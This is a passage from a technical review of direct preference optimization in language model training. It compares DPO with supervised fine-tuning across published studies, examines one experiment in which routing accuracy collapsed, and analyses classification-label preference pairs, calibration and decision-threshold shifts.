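If one model writes all the chosen responses and uses bold text in 80% of them, and another writes all the rejected responses and uses it in 30%, then picking the response with bold text, and guessing when both or neither have it, identifies the chosen response 75% of the time. More data does not help, because the same two models write every pair. With many models, the responses of a model that uses bold text often are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so bold text is a weaker predictor of which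 response was chosen.

A classifier that saw only formatting perfectly separated chosen from rejected responses on GSM8K answers from one of the fixed pairs. Preference accuracy, measured with a length-adjusted implicit reward, was about 27 points higher on fixed pairs than on the judged data, but the fixed pairs gave worse benchmark results. Drawing responses from nine models, without a judge, improved the average for three of the four models tested. These results fit the explanation, but Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, so they have not shown that style caused the poor results. It is also unclear why a fixed pair worked so well for Tülu. Training settings may be part of the reason, since Curci and colleagues found that fixed-pair data needed unusually low learning rates.

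### DPO in open model recipes

Most large developers do not publish scores for each stage of training, but the Allen Institute for AI does. According to Geng and colleagues, Tülu 3's preference data began with 271,000 prompts. Strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the responses and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-graded response became the chosen one and a lower-graded response the rejected one. DPO on this data produced the rise from 57.2 to 63.0 in the table above.

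*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the institute's later models. For the Think models, which reason at length before answering, the team used delta learning, with Qwen3 32B generating the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. On a 7B development version, SFT on the chosen responses lowered scores on all ten benchmarks, and the average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised the average to 72.9. For the Instruct models, which answer directly, the team combined fixed-pair data with judged data. The table gives the released 7B models' scores before and after DPO, averaged over three runs. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

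| Benchmark | Think: SFT / DPO | Instruct: SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 / 92.4 | 65.1 / 79.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 / 62.7 | 7.2 / 20.4 |
| BBH | 84.1 / 83.7 | 51.0 / 69.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 / 75.1 | 20.0 / 18.8 |
| IFEval | 77.9 / 75.9 | 81.7 / 82.0 |
| MMLU | 74.9 / 74.8 | 67.1 / 69.1 |
| GPQA | 45.8 / 48.6 | 30.0 / 37.9 |

The Instruct model's gains are far too large to be noise. The Think model's results are mixed, and its 2-point loss on MATH is probably real, because repeated runs of that test usually differ by only about a quarter of a point. The gains carried over to the next stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In single runs, that stage reached an average of 74.1 starting from the DPO model and 71.9 starting from the SFT model.

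These figures show what DPO can do when developers tune it for accuracy. The Olmo team chose the learning rate and the number of pairs using scores from its own evaluation suite, and it reports that stopping early was important. Tuning the same settings for conversational style could produce a different result.

### Five preference datasets compared

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, isolated the effect of the data by training eight models on each of five public preference datasets with the same settings. The models had one to eight billion parameters and had been through SFT only. The average over 14 benchmarks rose in 35 of the 40 combinations, and the largest fall was 1.4 points. The Tülu 3 preference data raised every model's average, by 1.3 to 4.3 points.

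Averages can hide large losses here too. Training a Llama model on Code-Preference-Pairs, which consists entirely of programming examples, barely changed its average score, from 50.1 to 50.2. Its HumanEval score rose from 57.9 to 70.7, but ARC-Challenge fell from 55.0 to 45.1 and HellaSwag from 60.4 to 53.4. A Qwen model trained on the same pairs gained about as much on HumanEval and lost nothing on the other two, so the outcome doesn't depend on the pairs alone.

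The preference labels were also noisy. An independent reward model used by Djuhera and colleagues agreed with the recorded preference in only 70% to 80% of pairs in four of the datasets. Accuracy usually rose anyway, which fits the argument that the chosen responses need only be better on average. For their own mixture, UltraMix, they kept pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label and favoured well-written prompts. UltraMix beat the Tülu 3 data on all eight models with 30% fewer pairs. But the team had adjusted the mixture after seeing where an earlier version did badly on the same benchmarks, so part of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

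### Results by model size, and the effect of answer format

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 training runs in a single codebase to compare methods under equal conditions. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, and SFT used the reference solutions. This is a test of DPO on data from the target task, with the following accuracies on GSM8K's test problems, in percent:

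| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 54.4 | 49.1 |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 | 14.4 |
| 7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 83.9 |

DPO raised the score at every size, and at 7B it did much better than SFT. The 3B model did worse than the 0.5B one because the strict scoring rule accepts a number only if the model presents it in the expected format. Li also scored some 3B runs under a more flexible rule. DPO raised the untrained model's strict score from 10.7% to 16.5% but lowered its flexible score from 62.9% to 42.9%. SFT lowered the flexible score to 44.3%. The same DPO run therefore counts as a gain of about 6 points or a loss of 20, depending on the scoring rule.

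The gain at 1.5B needs similar caution. Geng and colleagues measured 66.2% on GSM8K for the same untrained model under a different test setup, while Li measured 31.2%. Much of the improvement after DPO may therefore come from the model learning to present answers in the right format rather than from better arithmetic, though this is still useful to a developer whose software expects that format. The advantage over SFT is more robust at 7B, with flexible scores of 85.0% for DPO and 80.3% for SFT.

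Li also tested the 1.5B models on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which are unrelated to the training problems. The averages of the six trained models differed by only 0.47 points. The DPO model averaged 59.2%, compared with 59.3% before training. At 7B, its average was also within about 0.2 points of the starting score. This is good evidence that DPO can preserve unrelated abilities. However, the training was light, with at most 3,200 pairs per pass and a fifth of the learning rate that Kim and colleagues used when they found losses on five benchmarks. The three tests also compare the probabilities of answer options, so they would not detect changes in how the model writes its answers.

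Li's results suggest that DPO's loss function is not the main cause of lost accuracy. Li trained the 1.5B model with plain DPO and 19 variants, using five random seeds for each, and no variant was significantly better than plain DPO on GSM8K. SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over a response's length, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that developers gain little from new loss functions.

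The statistics support a somewhat weaker conclusion. Li required a p-value below 0.0026 because there were 19 comparisons. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, so a variant whose scores varied as much would have needed a lead of about 6 points to meet that threshold. ORPO, which adds an SFT term to the preference comparison, led by 4.1 points and failed the test. An improvement of that size would matter to most developers, but five seeds are too few to confirm it or rule it out.

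### Selected pairs and ordinary preferences

People who expect an alignment tax can accept nearly all of these results. In most of the experiments, researchers built the preference pairs so that the chosen response would be better at the kind of task the benchmarks measure. A larger model wrote the chosen response, GPT-4o graded it highly, or the prompts came from the benchmark's own training set. Many of Olmo 3's prompts concern mathematics, programming and science. These results show that DPO can improve accuracy when the preferences favor correct answers, but people who compare chatbot replies often choose them for other reasons.

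HelpSteer, the only dataset in the comparison by Djuhera and colleagues that relies on human ratings, is the closest test of ordinary preferences in this group. Training on it changed the average by −0.4 to +1.7 points and raised it in six of the eight models. This is mildly reassuring, but HelpSteer is small, and the reward model scored most of its chosen and rejected responses about equally, so it may have changed the models too little to do much harm. By contrast, Kim and colleagues measured a 5.4-point loss in Llama after training on the human comparisons in HH-RLHF.

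The starting models also differ. Tülu, Olmo 3 and all eight models in the dataset comparison had been through SFT but not preference tuning, so they had more to gain than the finished chat models that Kim and colleagues used. Geng and colleagues also tried weak pairs on a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and its average rose by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. The judged data of Curci and colleagues produced larger gains in instruction-tuned models, up to 3.8 points, but IFEval contributed the most in every case.

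## Classification tasks absent from the preference data

A developer might tune a model on preferences about how it explains things, then use it to sort incoming questions by type. If the preference pairs contain no sorting, the training never rewards a correct label. The benchmarks in the last two sections are only a rough guide here, because most test knowledge, mathematics or programming. Yuan tested this situation directly in the eight training runs that gave the earlier estimate of run-to-run noise. The 30-point loss in those runs was on a five-way labelling task, and the model kept most of its accuracy on two other tasks.

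### The model, the pairs and the tasks

Yuan's system uses the model Qwen3.5-4B to answer questions about the reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The SFT stage used 862 examples written by GPT-4o-mini, including prose answers, calls to software tools and routing labels for the type of question a user has asked.

The preference data consists of 647 pairs, 549 for training and 98 for checking. In the 447 style pairs, the chosen response is an analytical answer of about 200 words. To make the rejected response, GPT-4o-mini removed numbers, dates and references from an answer and cut it to about 90 words, so the two responses differ in factual content as well as style. In the other 200 pairs, both responses are short tool calls with identical arguments, but the rejected one names the wrong tool.

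The loss combines a preference term with an SFT term on the chosen response:

loss = −log σ(m) − 0.5 · log π_θ(y_w | x) / |y_w|

Here m is the reward margin, with each response's log-probability ratio divided by its length in tokens. Without that division, the model could lower the loss on the style pairs just by exploiting the difference in length. The division also lets the model move further from the reference model. Yuan set β to 0.5, which for a 250-token response is equivalent to a β of 0.002 in ordinary DPO, a fiftieth of the common value of 0.1.

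Training adjusted a LoRA adapter equal to 0.034% of the model's parameters, on top of a base model compressed to four bits per parameter. Each run made 180 updates with eight pairs per update, or about 2.6 passes through the training pairs. All eight runs started from the same SFT model and differed only in random seed.

| Task | Required output | SFT examples | Preference pairs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
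| Routing | One of five labels, such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE | 130 | 0 |
| Tool calls | A tool's name and arguments in JSON, a structured text format | 276 | 171 |
| Extraction | A company's stock symbol, a section and a filing date, in JSON | 0 | 0 |

Each task had 160 test items, and the model generated its answers with greedy decoding. The routing test had 32 items per label, so a model that always gave the same label would score 20%.

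### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero. If they do not, people often conclude that nothing changed, but the experiment may have been too small or noisy to detect a change. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, illustrate this with heart rates in two small groups. The difference was not significant, but the data also could not rule out a gap of more than three beats per minute.

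An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. The researcher sets a lower and an upper bound, then tests the hypothesis that the true difference is below the lower bound and the hypothesis that it is above the upper one. If the researcher can reject both at the 5% level, the results count as equivalent within those bounds. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the bounds. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends setting the bounds in advance, since a researcher who has seen the data could choose bounds that produce the desired result.

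Yuan set the bounds at 5 points either way, or 8 of the 160 test items. For extraction, the eight runs changed accuracy by −0.55 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.28. The interval extends on each side of the average by

1.895 × 2.28 / √8 = 1.53

where 1.895 is the multiplier for a 90% interval with eight runs. This gives a range of about −2.1 to +1.0, well inside the bounds.

That interval reflects variation between training runs but not the choice of test questions. Yuan therefore calculated a second interval by repeatedly resampling the 160 items. A task passed only if both intervals lay within the bounds and at least seven of the eight runs changed by no more than 5 points.

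| Task | Before | After | Change | Interval across runs | Interval across items | Runs within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 |
| Tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 |

Extraction passed. Tool calls narrowly failed because the interval across items extends just below −5. Both intervals for tool calls exclude zero, so accuracy almost certainly fell, but it is unclear whether it fell enough to matter.

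Across the eight runs, the model got 45 tool calls wrong that it had got right before DPO. It gave the wrong stock symbol in 35 of them and chose the wrong tool in only 7. The preference pairs penalised wrong tools, but the chosen and rejected calls in each pair had the same arguments, so the pairs never penalised a wrong symbol.

Routing failed in every run, with losses of 17 to 45 points. This went against the hypothesis in Yuan's written plan that all three tasks would stay within the bounds. Two of the eight runs repeated pilot runs that Yuan had seen before finalising the plan, but the average loss across the other six was still 32.5 points. Nobody outside the project verified the plan's date, which matters little for a loss this large but could matter for a borderline result such as the one for tool calls.

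### Invented labels and wrong labels

Yuan saved each model at several points in training and divided its routing errors into answers that did not begin with any of the five labels and answers that began with the wrong one. The table shows averages over the eight runs, in percent except for the margin.

| Updates | Reward margin | Routing: correct | Routing: invalid label | Routing: valid but wrong | Tool calls: correct |
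|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 93.8 | – | – | 98.8 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 85.2 | 0.1 | 14.8 | 91.9 |
| 24–30 | 1.09 | 81.6 | 0.7 | 17.7 | 93.9 |
| 84–98 | 3.12 | 58.7 | 19.6 | 21.7 | 89.1 |
| 112–138 | 5.13 | 62.6 | 13.3 | 24.1 | 93.0 |
| 180 | 6.73 | 63.6 | 10.6 | 25.8 | 95.2 |

The model lost 8.6 points on routing within 20 updates, when it had seen only 160 pairs. Nearly all its errors at that stage were valid but wrong labels. Training used the full learning rate from the first update, which may have caused part of this early drop.

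Accuracy then fell by another 22.9 points while the margin grew from about 1 to about 3. Most of that fall came from invalid labels, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. The model still wrote in capitals with underscores, as the task required, but it made up labels from the subject of the question. It did this less often later in training, which is why accuracy recovered slightly. The share of valid but wrong labels kept rising, so the model did not get better at choosing the right category.

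The recovery varied widely between runs. When the margin reached 3, accuracy ranged from 44% to 65%. By the end, one run had risen from 61% to 77%, and the worst from 44% to only 49%.

The measured effect on tool calls also depends on when training stops. At a margin of about 3, average tool-call accuracy was nearly 10 points below its starting level, and one run had fallen to 77%. A developer who stopped there would have seen lower accuracy on two tasks instead of one.

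### A scoring error that resembled a collapse

At a margin of about 3, average extraction accuracy also fell sharply, to 61.6%, under strict matching, which accepts only the exact expected text. In one run it was 55.0%, with 72 of the 160 answers marked wrong. In 69 of those 72, the model had found the right section but written its name differently, for example "7A" instead of "Item 7A". The stock symbols and dates in those answers were all correct.

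Yuan wrote a rule that compares only the section's number and letter. Under this rule, that run's accuracy was 98.1% and the eight-run average was 98.8%. Yuan found the problem in a pilot run and finalized the rule before the main runs, so it is less likely to have been tailored to the final results. By the end of training, only 9% of answers still used the shortened form.

The change in wording could still break a program that looks up "Item 7A" but receives "7A". A line of code can fix that formatting problem, whereas a model that can no longer find the section would need retraining.

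Formatting cannot explain the routing loss in the same way, because the routing scorer already ignored capitalisation and any text after the label. Even if it had also counted every invalid label as correct, final accuracy would have been 63.6% + 10.6% = 74.2%, still 19.5 points below the starting level. Well over half of the loss therefore came from the model choosing the wrong category out of the five, so forcing it to choose a valid label would not have solved the problem.

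### Where the reward margin came from

Over training, the average log-probability per token rose by 0.05 for the chosen responses and fell by 14.2 for the rejected ones. With β at 0.5, this gives a margin of 0.5 × (0.05 + 14.2), or about 7.1. A fall of 14.2 makes each token of a rejected response, on average, more than a million times less probable. At every point Yuan measured, at least 96% of the margin came from the fall in the rejected responses' log-probability.

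The chosen responses kept their probability, probably because of the SFT term. The model therefore avoided likelihood displacement on its training pairs, but it still lost its ability to route questions. A developer who tracked only the probability of the chosen responses would not have detected this loss.

The 96% figure describes how the margin grew, not what damaged routing. The preference term pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's down, while the SFT term also pushes the chosen response's probability up. All three change the same parameters. The chosen response's probability may stay flat because strong opposing effects on it happen to cancel, but the same updates could still affect other tasks.

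The margin also depends on the model's numerical precision. When Yuan loaded the same adapters onto an uncompressed copy of Qwen3.5-4B, the final margin was 2.95 instead of 7.12. The style pairs had a larger margin than the tool pairs on the compressed model but a smaller one on the uncompressed model. A margin of 3 is therefore not a general danger level. Yuan ran the routing test only on the compressed model, so the loss on the uncompressed one could be different.

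Yuan also measured the probability of the correct test answers under the uncompressed model before and after DPO. The average log-probability per token fell by 1.47 for routing, 1.04 for tool calls and 0.15 for extraction, so a typical token of a correct answer kept about 23%, 35% and 86% of its earlier probability. Routing and tool calls lost similar amounts of probability, even though routing lost almost nine times as many points of accuracy. Under greedy decoding, the correct tokens in a tool call can lose a lot of probability without changing the answer, as long as they remain the most probable.

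### Why routing suffered and extraction did not

Yuan favors output format as the explanation for the pattern. Style pairs make up 69% of the preference data and reward long prose, and a single label is the output least like long prose. Absence from the preference data does not explain the pattern, because extraction was absent from both the preference data and the SFT data.

The errors fit this explanation only loosely. The model wrote short labels in the right typographic style but got the category wrong. If it had become too wordy to route questions, it would have answered with sentences.

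Familiar content may have protected extraction accuracy. At least 81 of the 160 extraction test items involved the same company and section as a filing used for the preference pairs, while routing had no such overlap. The tasks also differ in that the model can copy an extraction answer from the passage it receives, whereas routing depends on how the system's designer defined the boundaries between five categories. The SFT stage had taught those boundaries with only 130 examples, and more training without such examples might well erode this recently learned convention before it affects the ability to copy. Yuan tested only three tasks, too few to separate these explanations.

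### The SFT term as a possible cause

The SFT term may have caused some of the damage. About 15% of the examples in the SFT stage were routing labels, but the SFT term in the DPO stage used only the chosen responses, which were prose answers and tool calls. This term continued the supervised training on a narrower set of examples, which can cause forgetting even without a preference comparison. Thakkar and colleagues found that SFT on chosen responses often lowered the exam scores of instruction-tuned models more than DPO did.

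Supervised training on style can also change how a model answers an unrelated classification task. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B with SFT on 519 Korean answers rewritten to be short and free of lists. After training, the model chose a definite answer 0.82 percentage points more often on ambiguous social questions for which the correct choice is "unknown", averaged over three runs.

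Han also trained control models on the same prompts with the same settings, but with the original long answers as targets. These models chose a definite answer 1.53 points less often than the untrained model. Changing only the form of the target answers shifted the result by about 2.3 points, nearly three times the difference a simple before-and-after comparison would give. This effect is much smaller than Yuan's 30 points, so SFT could have contributed to the routing loss, but the result does not show that it explains most of it.

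Two further sets of training runs, one using only the preference term and the other only the SFT term, would show how much each part of Yuan's loss contributed to the damage. Both would start from the same SFT model and use the same pairs, seeds and number of updates. If routing collapsed in either set, the term used in that set would be enough to cause the damage by itself. If it collapsed in neither, the damage would depend on the combination.

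Yuan leaves the run without the SFT term to future work. Removing the term would probably change how fast the margin grows and how far the model moves from its reference, so it would help to compare the runs at equal KL divergence as well as after equal numbers of updates. Yuan considered capping the margin to test whether its size causes the loss, but dropped the idea because a cap would also change the total amount of optimisation.

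Even with those runs, the finding would apply only to one small model and synthetic pairs that are easy to tell apart. Human preference pairs are usually harder to tell apart, and a model trained on them might not suppress the rejected responses as heavily.

### Other models before and after DPO

There was an early hint of the same problem in legal classification. *SaulLM-7B* (2024) introduced a language model for law and tested it on LegalBench-Instruct, whose tasks include deciding whether a telemarketer broke a particular rule. The paper reports that general models tuned with DPO tended to score below their instruction-tuned counterparts, and suggests that generic preference tuning does not suit such specialised tasks. The comparison used different released models, so DPO was not the only difference between them.

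The follow-up work, *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024), compared a single 54-billion-parameter legal model before and after DPO. The preference data combined general pairs with synthetic legal ones, so the tasks were at least partly covered. The paper reports improvement on most tasks, but in two of the five categories more tasks got worse than improved. It attributes many of the losses on legal interpretation questions to longer answers that the scoring program could not read.

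*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a more extreme change in format. The benchmark prompt called for only the letter of the answer. The share of replies that complied was 99% before SFT, 70% after SFT and 10% after DPO on a dataset that rewarded length. On 84 questions about Hong Kong law, the larger of the paper's two models fell from 89.29% to 77.38%, a net loss of ten questions. The paper attributes this to 29 replies that did not start with an option letter. But only 19 of the 84 answers were marked wrong, so at least ten of those replies must have been marked correct. Formatting could account for the whole loss, but the figures do not prove it. DPO also raised the average benchmark score of both models, by 10.2 points for the smaller and 2.3 for the larger.

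Other results show almost no change. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports scores for a 1.5-billion-parameter model after SFT and after DPO. On Russian natural language inference, a three-way classification task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 47.8%. Accuracy on Russian reading comprehension fell from 64.0% to 63.1%, while the score for following instructions rose from 40.7% to 56.2%. The model's behaviour evidently changed a good deal with little loss of accuracy on the classification task, though the model was not very good at that task to begin with.

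*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used preference pairs to teach models updated facts, then tested them on six general benchmarks. The average score changed by +0.2 points for a Qwen3 model, −1.3 for a Llama model and −2.1 for a Gemma 4 model. Five of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice tests scored by the probability the model assigns to each option, so they would miss a tendency to invent labels, which caused roughly a third of the routing loss in Yuan's experiment.

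These small changes are weaker evidence of preserved accuracy than Yuan's extraction result. Yuan knew of no earlier DPO study that used a pre-registered equivalence test as its main measure of capability. Without equivalence bounds and a confidence interval, a fall of 0.6 points in natural language inference could reflect no real change or a loss of several points that noise partly hid.

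## Preference pairs made from correct and incorrect class labels

Yuan's preference pairs contained no routing labels, so one possible remedy for the collapse in routing accuracy is to include them. In a label-derived pair, the chosen response carries the correct class label and the rejected response carries a wrong one. Any labelled dataset can supply such pairs. But SFT can use the same labels directly, so DPO is worth the extra work only if it yields higher accuracy from them.

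### Two labels

Let z be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, and let z_ref be the same quantity under the reference model. If the model gives all its probability to these two labels, the losses on one example are

SFT: −log σ(z)

DPO: −log σ(β(z − z_ref))

Both losses fall as z rises. With two labels, naming the wrong one adds no information, because the correct one implies it. But SFT and DPO differ in how confident they make the model. Suppose 75% of one kind of message is urgent. SFT reaches its minimum when the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.75. At DPO's minimum, the same 3-to-1 preference multiplies the reference model's odds of "urgent" by a very large factor when β is small, as discussed earlier. Both models will usually answer "urgent" and be right 75% of the time, but the DPO model will be almost certain every time.

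Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found roughly this pattern, including on tasks with more than two labels. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a mixture of seven tasks, once with SFT and once with DPO. For DPO, the rejected response was a randomly chosen wrong label. The table shows the four classification tasks. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

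| Task | Accuracy: before / SFT / DPO | Calibration error: before / SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 84.4 / 89.3 / 89.2 | 14.9 / 1.3 / 10.5 |
| AG News (4 topics) | 85.6 / 90.4 / 89.5 | 13.2 / 2.2 / 10.1 |
| CommonsenseQA (5 options) | 78.2 / 83.5 / 81.8 | 19.6 / 1.4 / 17.2 |
| HellaSwag (4 options) | 79.6 / 91.3 / 89.4 | 18.2 / 4.0 / 10.0 |

DPO raised accuracy on all four tasks, by 5.5 points on average, so label-derived pairs can improve a classifier. SFT raised it by 6.7 points and left the model far better calibrated. Calibration matters to a developer who wants to send uncertain cases to a person, because an overconfident model often has high confidence in its wrong answers.

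Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, also found little difference in accuracy. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with a two-way output layer to predict whether two Quora questions had the same meaning. They used 283,011 question pairs for training, with the correct label as the chosen response and the other label as the rejected one, and 40,430 pairs for testing.

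| Training | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87 | 89.21 |
| DPO only | 89.46 | 88.83 |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77 | 89.12 |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05 | 89.43 |

The best run beat SFT by 0.18 points, or about 73 questions. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and chose its best epoch using the same questions on which they report results, so they rightly treat these differences as descriptive.

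The printed loss also omits the reference model. It is −log σ(βz), which equals the SFT loss when β is 1. The paper uses a β of 0.2, which divides z by five. If the code follows the formula, the "DPO only" run was ordinary supervised training with a rescaled output, so it is unsurprising that it nearly matched SFT. In that case, the result is little evidence of how DPO performs with a reference model.

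### Choosing the likeliest wrong label

With three or more labels, the rejected label does carry information, because it identifies which mistake the model should avoid. In *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs*, Mahajan and Rangaswamy (2025) classified Indian examples of extreme speech as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on 3,156 examples and then ran it on 790 others to build preference pairs. For each of the 790, they used the human annotators' label as the chosen response and the model's most probable wrong label as the rejected one.

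| Class (test items) | F1 after SFT | F1 after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory (411) | 74.85 | 75.02 |
| Exclusionary (279) | 52.37 | 50.19 |
| Dangerous (297) | 81.33 | 80.00 |
| Macro-F1 | 69.52 | 68.40 |

Mahajan and Rangaswamy conclude that DPO has no benefit over SFT for text classification, because its design suits style and preference rather than telling classes apart. Their result only weakly supports such a general claim. If the model predicted "exclusionary" about as often as before, the drop in that class is about six fewer correct answers out of 279. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.20 after SFT, 1.3 points below the 8-billion-parameter model, so a gap of 1.1 points between two single runs could easily be noise.

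It is also unclear whether any method could have done better with the extra data. Mahajan and Rangaswamy did not continue SFT on the same 790 examples, which would have been the natural comparison. Human annotators often disagree about such posts, and all the fine-tuned models scored between 65 and 72, so the labels may limit what a model can achieve. Each pair also leaves one wrong label out of the loss, which may be a problem because that label can gain probability, as in the earlier three-label example.

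### Simple and difficult clinical tasks

The best-known argument for using DPO on classification comes from medicine. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with SFT followed by DPO on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The correct answer was the chosen response and an incorrect answer was the rejected one. Both stages used the same training examples.

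One task was to tell patients with a urinary tract infection from those who only had white blood cells in their urine. Another was to triage patient messages, deciding whether each was urgent and whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply. The models also answered open-ended questions from medical exams. An earlier preprint, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), also included the task of choosing among three causes of low blood sodium from laboratory values.

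| Task (test items) | Llama3: base / SFT / DPO | Mistral: base / SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection, F1 (200) | 0.63 / 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Low sodium, F1 (200) | 0.18 / 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.16 / 0.16 |
| Who should reply, F1 (200) | 0.55 / 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.49 / 0.58 / 0.66 |
| Urgency, F1 (200) | 0.81 / 0.79 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.87 / 0.85 |
| Exam questions, accuracy (410) | 7% / 28% / 36% | 22% / 33% / 40% |

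On the task of choosing who should reply, the journal abstract gives Mistral's score after SFT as 0.52 instead of 0.58. DPO led to statistically significant improvements for both models on that task and on exam questions. On the urgency task, the improvement was significant only for Llama3.

Savage and colleagues conclude that SFT is enough for simple classification, while DPO helps with harder tasks. They suggest that SFT strengthens word associations, whereas the contrast between good and bad examples lets a model recognise more complex patterns. The conclusion about simple classification is sound for this test, since SFT left almost no room for improvement on urinary infections. But the proposed explanation fits the triage results poorly, because with only two labels the rejected one adds no information. It also fits poorly with the sodium task, where DPO brought no significant improvement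 even though the task was difficult.

A simpler explanation is that the model could still learn more from the labels after SFT. Training on 1,300 labelled examples raised Llama3's F1 only from 0.55 to 0.58 on the choice of who should reply. DPO then trained the model again on the same labels. Savage and colleagues tried several learning rates and trained until the validation error levelled off, but they did not compare DPO with a second round of SFT.

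### Shifts in the decision threshold

Part of the triage gain came from a change in how readily the models gave each answer. In the preprint by Savage and colleagues, Llama3 after SFT assigned a physician to only 34% of the messages that needed one (its sensitivity) and a medical assistant to 99% of the rest (its specificity). After DPO, its sensitivity was 80% and its specificity was 84%. A model can raise one and lower the other just by moving its decision threshold, without getting better at telling the classes apart.

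DPO can move the threshold if one label is chosen more often than the other. Suppose 60 pairs prefer "urgent" and 40 prefer "routine", and imagine a model that ignores the messages and can only add a constant b to the log-odds of "urgent". The loss is lowest when

b = ln(60/40) / β

With β at 0.1, b is about 4.1, which multiplies the odds of "urgent" by 58 for every message. Real training normally stops well before that point, and a real model does learn from the text, but the mix of pairs can still push it towards one answer.

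Gupta, Kumar and Sinha (2026), in *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, used DPO to make a classifier miss fewer polarizing social media posts. The classifier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote a short structured analysis of each post and then a label of 0 or 1. After SFT, it missed about half the polarized posts in a development set of 160 posts. To make preference pairs, they sampled several analyses of each post and preferred those with the correct label. They also ranked false positives above false negatives because they considered missing a polarized post more harmful than flagging a harmless one.

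After DPO, the model found 46 of the 59 polarized posts in the development set, up from 30, but false positives rose from 6 to 19. Macro-F1 rose from 0.738 to 0.789, although the model made only three fewer errors in total.

The ranking of false positives above false negatives cannot have caused this shift, because no pair can contain both kinds of error. The only possible error on a polarized post is a false negative, and the only possible error on a non-polarized post is a false positive. The mix of pairs is a more likely cause. In later experiments with a larger model, Mistral-Nemo, 62% of the pairs corrected false positives. Recall for polarized posts fell from 82.7% to 80.9%, and precision rose from 71.9% to 73.6%.

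Signal detection theory offers a rough way to separate a moved threshold from better discrimination. It assumes that the model's scores for the two classes form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

separation = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

where z(p) is the point below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. Moving the threshold changes sensitivity and specificity but leaves the separation the same. The table applies this formula to the published triage figures and to the polarization test set of 1,452 posts. Gupta and colleagues tested DPO there with 721 pairs, and with 330 pairs that remained after they removed duplicates and filtered by length.

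| Task and model | Sensitivity: SFT / DPO | Specificity: SFT / DPO | Separation: SFT / DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician needed, Llama3 | 34% / 80% | 99% / 84% | 1.9 / 1.8 |
| Physician needed, Mistral | 25% / 64% | 95% / 89% | 1.0 / 1.6 |
| Urgent, Llama3 | 76% / 63% | 69% / 90% | 1.2 / 1.6 |
| Urgent, Mistral | 64% / 76% | 83% / 78% | 1.3 / 1.5 |
| Polarized, 330 pairs | 70% / 75% | 85% / 83% | 1.6 / 1.6 |
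| Polarized, 721 pairs | 70% / 88% | 85% / 70% | 1.6 / 1.7 |

A shift in the decision threshold can explain all of Llama3's gain in choosing who should reply. Mistral seems to have improved at the task itself, beyond any shift in its threshold. These estimates are imprecise because each triage test had only 200 messages, and a specificity near 99% depends on one or two of them.

In the urgency results, Llama3's F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.91, but the share of urgent messages it caught fell from 76% to 63%. At 63% sensitivity, F1 for the urgent class can be at most 0.77, so the published score must be for the non-urgent class or an average. Relying on that score alone can be misleading, because a clinic would probably care more about the missed urgent messages.

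In the polarization task, macro-F1 was 0.780 after SFT, 0.789 after DPO with 330 pairs and 0.764 after DPO with 721. Gupta and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the larger set, but the model trained on 721 pairs separated the classes at least as well as the others. It missed 94 fewer polarized posts than the SFT model but flagged 137 more non-polarized ones, so its main problem was that its threshold for labeling a post polarized was too low. A developer could try raising it. Lowering the SFT model's threshold might also have matched the gain from 330 pairs without any DPO.

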